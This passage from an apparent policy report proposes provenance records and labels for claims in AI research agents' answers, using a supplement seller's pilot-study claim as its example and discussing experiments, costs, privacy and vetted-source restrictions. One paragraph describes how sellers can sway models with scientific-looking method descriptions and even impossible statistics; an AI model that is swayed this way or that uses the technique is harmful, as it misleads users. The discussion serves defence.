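| Searches | The brand name with "fall asleep faster", the brand name with "clinical trial", and the main ingredient with "systematic review" |
| Pages read | The seller's product page, four blogs and a medical review of the ingredient |
| Pages rejected | A shop listing that copies the seller's text, and a trial of a different ingredient |
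| Passages | The seller's sentence about the pilot study and the funding note at the bottom of the page |
| Dates | Seller's page 2021, blogs 2022 to 2024, medical review 2025 |
| Shared origins | Three blogs link to the seller. The fourth has no link but uses the same wording, so the system marks it as a probable copy |
| Conflicts | The medical review found little effect from the ingredient but didn't test this product |
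| Checks | Software matched the quotation to the page. A model classified the sources. No person reviewed the answer |
| Gaps | The system found no published report of the pilot study |

The second and third searches matter most here, because an agent that had searched only with the seller's words would not have found the medical review, and its record would have shown no conflicts. An auditor who sees the list of searches can tell whether an empty "conflicts" entry means that sources agree or that the agent never looked for disagreement. The review's finding should also appear in the answer, since it is the best available evidence about the ingredient.

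Software can fill in the searches, addresses and dates from its logs. The kind of source and the probable copying are judgements, and the record should label them as judgements. Operators could also search the records, so if the seller withdrew its claim, a company could find all the stored answers that depended on it and correct them together.

The label has to stay attached to its claim as the claim passes from one agent to the next. Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about 100 sets of pages with a weak origin, and it identified the problem in 97. When they had it write a summary and answer the question from that summary alone, the answer called the claim established in 76 cases. Attaching the model's own verdict to the summary reduced that number to 3.

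Models pass along mistaken verdicts about sources as readily as correct ones. In a further test, Jiao and colleagues used a weaker model to classify the sources. When it wrongly marked a weak claim as independently supported, the models that received the verdict called the claim established in 159 of 164 cases. A company would need to test the component that classifies sources with particular care, because one error could spread through many reports. The experiments passed along only one claim at a time, so they don't show how well passing along verdicts would work in a long report.

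### Objections to the two layers

A research report can contain hundreds of claims, and labels as long as the supplement's would add more than 3,000 words for every 100 claims. A report should label only the claims on which its conclusion depends, and use one label for several claims from the same source. The system might choose those claims badly, but an auditor could use the full record to check the choice. Labels on individual claims also can't show that a report as a whole is one-sided. Einarsson and colleagues suggest a separate check for balance.

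Labels could also falsely reassure readers. Some readers take "high confidence" to mean that the system has already verified an answer, and they may read "checked" the same way, so the label states exactly what the system checked and always has a "not checked" line. Readers might still assume that an unlabeled claim has passed some test. An experiment could show the labels to half of its participants and compare how much each group believes well-sourced and badly sourced claims. The labels help if they widen the gap in belief between the two kinds of claim, but not if they raise belief in both equally.

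Sellers could adapt too, by adding named authors and described methods once they learned that systems favour pages with both. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), researchers gave models several sources that made competing claims. Adding a description of a valid method with statistics made the weakest source the most influential, and mathematically impossible statistics worked nearly as well. The models apparently favoured sources that looked scientific. A system should therefore check whether reported numbers are possible and call sources "independent" only when it has positive evidence, such as separate data. The disclosure would make deception harder but couldn't prevent it, because a determined seller could still pay for a second study or hide its links to a blogger.

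The classifications may be biased. The label "the seller" is fairly uncontroversial, but people will argue over whether a news site is partisan or a think tank is an interested party. Einarsson and colleagues mention the option of leaving source labels to independent bodies or experts, so that the institution giving the answers doesn't also judge its sources. Describing sources instead of scoring them reduces the problem, and the design could also let publishers challenge their descriptions. Where disagreements remain, the agent could label a source's independence as disputed.

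Vetting also costs money. The Icelandic service paid its reviewers about €10.45 per answer, so human review of a million answers at that rate would cost more than €10 million. An automatic check is far cheaper, though Einarsson and colleagues note that it adds a second pass to every question. Rasheed and colleagues reply that software can check the links in a stored graph within milliseconds per claim, and that finding errors after publication costs more. But that time covers only links the system has already recorded, and finding out who wrote a page and whether they copied it takes additional searches. It would make sense to run those searches for questions about health, money and law, but not for recipes.

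A detailed record also creates a privacy problem. The driver's record would show what he asked about his spine and his lawsuit, and his opponents might want to see it. Zero data retention would protect him but leave an auditor with nothing to examine. As a compromise, the company could give him the complete record and keep only the part about the sources, without his name or the wording of his question. Even that part could reveal something about him if his question was unusual enough.

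### Restricting the sources instead

A service could avoid much of this work by answering only from sources that people have already vetted. A medical search tool restricted to reviewed literature would not have retrieved the supplement seller's page. It would have reported that it found no test of the product, which is better than confidently reporting 40%. This restriction works well in fields with a large, current and carefully reviewed literature.

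Restricting a tool to approved sources works badly elsewhere. The Icelandic archive's roughly 670 relevant articles left about half of the questions unanswered. Expanding an archive takes expert time, and its articles go out of date. A restricted tool could also miss the first report of a dangerous product if it appears on a small website that nobody has approved yet.

Restriction also gives considerable power to whoever maintains the list. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of this, particularly for a public body, because it conflicts with open access to information. They don't recommend any single remedy, but they mention the lighter option of letting users decide which sites or kinds of source a search may use. Google's research agent already offers some choice. Letting users decide avoids central control but helps only those who choose well. Someone who already believes in the supplement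 might pick the seller's website and the four blogs.

A service that combines a vetted archive with web search could put the short label on claims that come from unvetted pages. It would also need to disclose when it uses the archive. When a search finds no evidence, the user should know whether it covered a few hundred approved articles or the whole web.
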